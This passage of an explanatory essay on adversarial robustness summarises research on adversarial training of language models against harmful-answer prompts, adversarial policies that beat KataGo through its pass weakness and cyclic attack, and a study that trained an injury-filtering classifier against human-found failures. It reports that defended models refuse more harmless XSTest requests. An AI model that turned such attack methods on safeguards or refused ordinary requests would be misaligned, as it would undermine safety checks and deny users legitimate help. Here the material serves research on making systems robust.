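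They conclude that training prompts must come from the part of natural language that tends to produce harmful answers. A simpler explanation is that the least effective prompts failed even against the undefended model, so they gave training little to correct. Choosing the most effective prompts is also a search for the worst case, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of that search from the benefit of covering the distribution better.

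The new method made both models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Llama3-8B's compliance fell from 66.0% to 46.4%, the same as with perturbed embeddings alone. Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 74.8% to 46.4%, compared with 54.4% with perturbed embeddings alone. Llama3-8B lost little general knowledge, but Qwen2.5-14B's scores on two sets of science questions fell by 3.5 to 4.6 percentage points.

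### A Go program that lost to a weak player

Robustness would seem easier to achieve in Go. An attacker can make only legal moves, and the best programs play far better than people. These programs also learn by playing against themselves, so their training already includes an opponent trying to win.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to propose moves and estimate who is winning, and it searches through possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. The researchers estimate that at 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

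The researchers trained an adversary program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. It first learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's.

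Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass and trained the adversary again, and it found the cyclic attack. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's evaluation did not register the danger until it was too late. The adversary won over 97% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, and 72% when it used ten million. The adversary otherwise played poorly, and human amateurs could beat it.

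The positions in these games are legal and involve no tampering with the input, but they rarely come up when KataGo plays itself. As with the reworded prompts, an unusual situation is enough to cause the failure, without a small perturbation to the input.

### Retraining and new adversaries

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This seemed to work at first. According to the attack project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without search.

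In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested KataGo's later networks and two further defences. They trained new adversaries against each defence, usually starting from an earlier adversary. The table also includes Wang and colleagues' previous results. "Share of computation" is the computation used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, relative to that used to train the network it attacked.

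| Network under attack | KataGo's visits | Share of computation | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, June 2022 | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| Retrained, May 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| Retrained, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| The same, different adversary | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Retrained, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| The same | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
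| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| The same | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| The same, different adversary | 512 | 5% | 81% |

The retrained networks were harder to beat than the original, but adversaries could still beat them. The May 2024 network had trained on positions from the adversaries that beat its predecessor, yet a new adversary won most games against it at both levels of search. Training that adversary from the May 2023 adversary took only 293 more GPU-days, calculated by subtracting the published totals. KataGo had used about 15,600 GPU-days in the meantime, mostly to improve its general playing strength.

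A test against the old adversary alone would have missed all this, just as testing only familiar attacks made the deepfake detectors look robust.

In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues made robustness the main aim. For nine rounds, they alternated between training an adversary and retraining KataGo against it, and 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary. The final network lost only a few percent of its games to any earlier adversary, as long as it searched a little, but it still often lost to the next adversary trained against it.

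This defence did limit some attacks. An adversary trained from an early starting point, without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original adversary had adapted much more easily to deeper search. The defence also reduced playing strength, and the original network beat the hardened one in 66% of games with equal search.

The theory of unknown perturbation sets makes this outcome less surprising. A learner may have to be attacked successfully very many times before it becomes robust, so nine rounds may be too few. Training the adversaries to find the attacks also took 18 times as much computation as training the defence.

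### Why the cyclic attack kept coming back

David Wu, KataGo's developer, offered an explanation in a comment on the post *Beyond the Board*. Cyclic groups vary in size, in the stones inside and around them, and in which groups are racing to capture each other, with too many combinations to list. Ordinary fights between groups vary just as much, but they are common in self-play. Cyclic groups are rare there, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over to them well enough. Each adversary finds one of many weaknesses, and its search stops once it wins.

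Tseng and colleagues' results in Go, where there are no pixels or perturbation budgets, agree with the explanation based on gaps in the training data. Nearly all the new adversaries used some version of the cyclic attack, with different shapes inside the ring. The differences look minor to a person, and an amateur who takes over from the program at the right moment can defend against all these versions.

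One adversary instead got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no reason, after which a rule against repeating an earlier board position stopped the network from recapturing. Wu found that the network's outputs didn't change when he switched to a different version of the rule, even though its input includes the moves the rule forbids. He suggests that the network ignores the rule because the rule almost never affects which move is best. The MNIST filters that discarded faint backgrounds may have failed for a similar reason.

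The weakness might instead have come from the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and could have trouble with a ring that spans half of it. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. An adversary still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so removing the convolutions doesn't remove the weakness. The transformer had trained for far less time than KataGo, and the adversary used more than four times as much computation, so the result doesn't show that such a program takes little computation to beat. The original adversary, which had never played against the transformer, also won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

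Mixing convolutional and transformer layers may make a Go network harder to attack. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated the two in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On positions from 24 games that the original adversary had played, the estimated chance of a successful attack fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. The mixed network also played better. But the test used recorded games, and no adversary had trained against the new network. KataGo's retrained networks had also done well against the original adversary before new adversaries beat them.

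The latest network Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024, and KataGo has continued to train since then. In July 2026 the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin had studied KataGo for months, but the newspaper says he played for territory in the deciding game and mentions no cyclic attack. The match is evidence about KataGo's general strength against a well-prepared opponent, not about whether a newly trained adversary could still beat the current network on even terms.

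### How often such failures occur

An adversary's win rate measures how reliably it can cause a failure that took thousands of GPU-days to find, not how often that failure occurs in ordinary games, where hardly anyone tries to build a ring. The language-model figures have the same limitation. Three of the five attacks made about 1,000 attempts at each behaviour, and only one had to succeed. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time, but a user who tries once almost always gets a refusal. Cases like these prove that serious failures exist in strong systems, but they don't show how often people would encounter them.

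In an earlier experiment, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues measured both the effort needed to find a failure and the failure rate on ordinary inputs (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). They trained a classifier to filter the output of a program that reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. The classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character is injured. The researchers chose injuries as a harmless, easily recognised substitute for a catastrophic error.

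The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, then ran three rounds of adversarial training. In the first round, paid workers wrote injurious continuations that the classifier accepted. In the second, a language model paraphrased them, and in the third, workers used an editing tool to find more. In each round, the researchers removed one ordinary example for every adversarial example they added, so a larger training set can't explain the improvement.

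After adversarial training, workers with the tool took an average of 26 minutes to find a new failure, up from 13. Workers without it took 44 minutes, up from 20, but this comparison was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 44 minutes runs from 31 to 67. The remaining failures were milder, and more of them only implied an injury. Most of the inputs that caused failures in the final classifier also caused failures in earlier versions, so they probably exposed old weaknesses that training had missed.

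Both measurements used kinds of attack that the classifier had been trained on. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the workers had, partly because they searched differently. Doubling the time it takes to find a failure is also only modest protection against a determined attacker, who still needs less than an hour.

On ordinary inputs, adversarial training made no measurable difference. Among 100,033 new continuations, 2,447 contained an injury, and the first and last classifiers each missed two of these. Most of this reliability came from a very strict threshold. The final classifier rejected any continuation that scored above 0.18%, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. That did little damage here because the program could write another sentence, and raters found the filtered stories almost as good as the unfiltered ones. A system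 that has to answer a particular question can't discard as many acceptable answers.

Two failures in 2,447 are also too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%, so adversarial training might have halved or doubled it without the test showing the change. Detecting a halving reliably would take roughly 50 failures by the weaker classifier, or about 60,000 injurious continuations. People would have to label some 2.5 million examples to find that many, given how rarely injuries occurred in the test. Ziegler and colleagues therefore used the time needed to find a failure as one of their main measures. It indicates how hard an attacker has to work, but it can't be converted into a failure rate for ordinary use.
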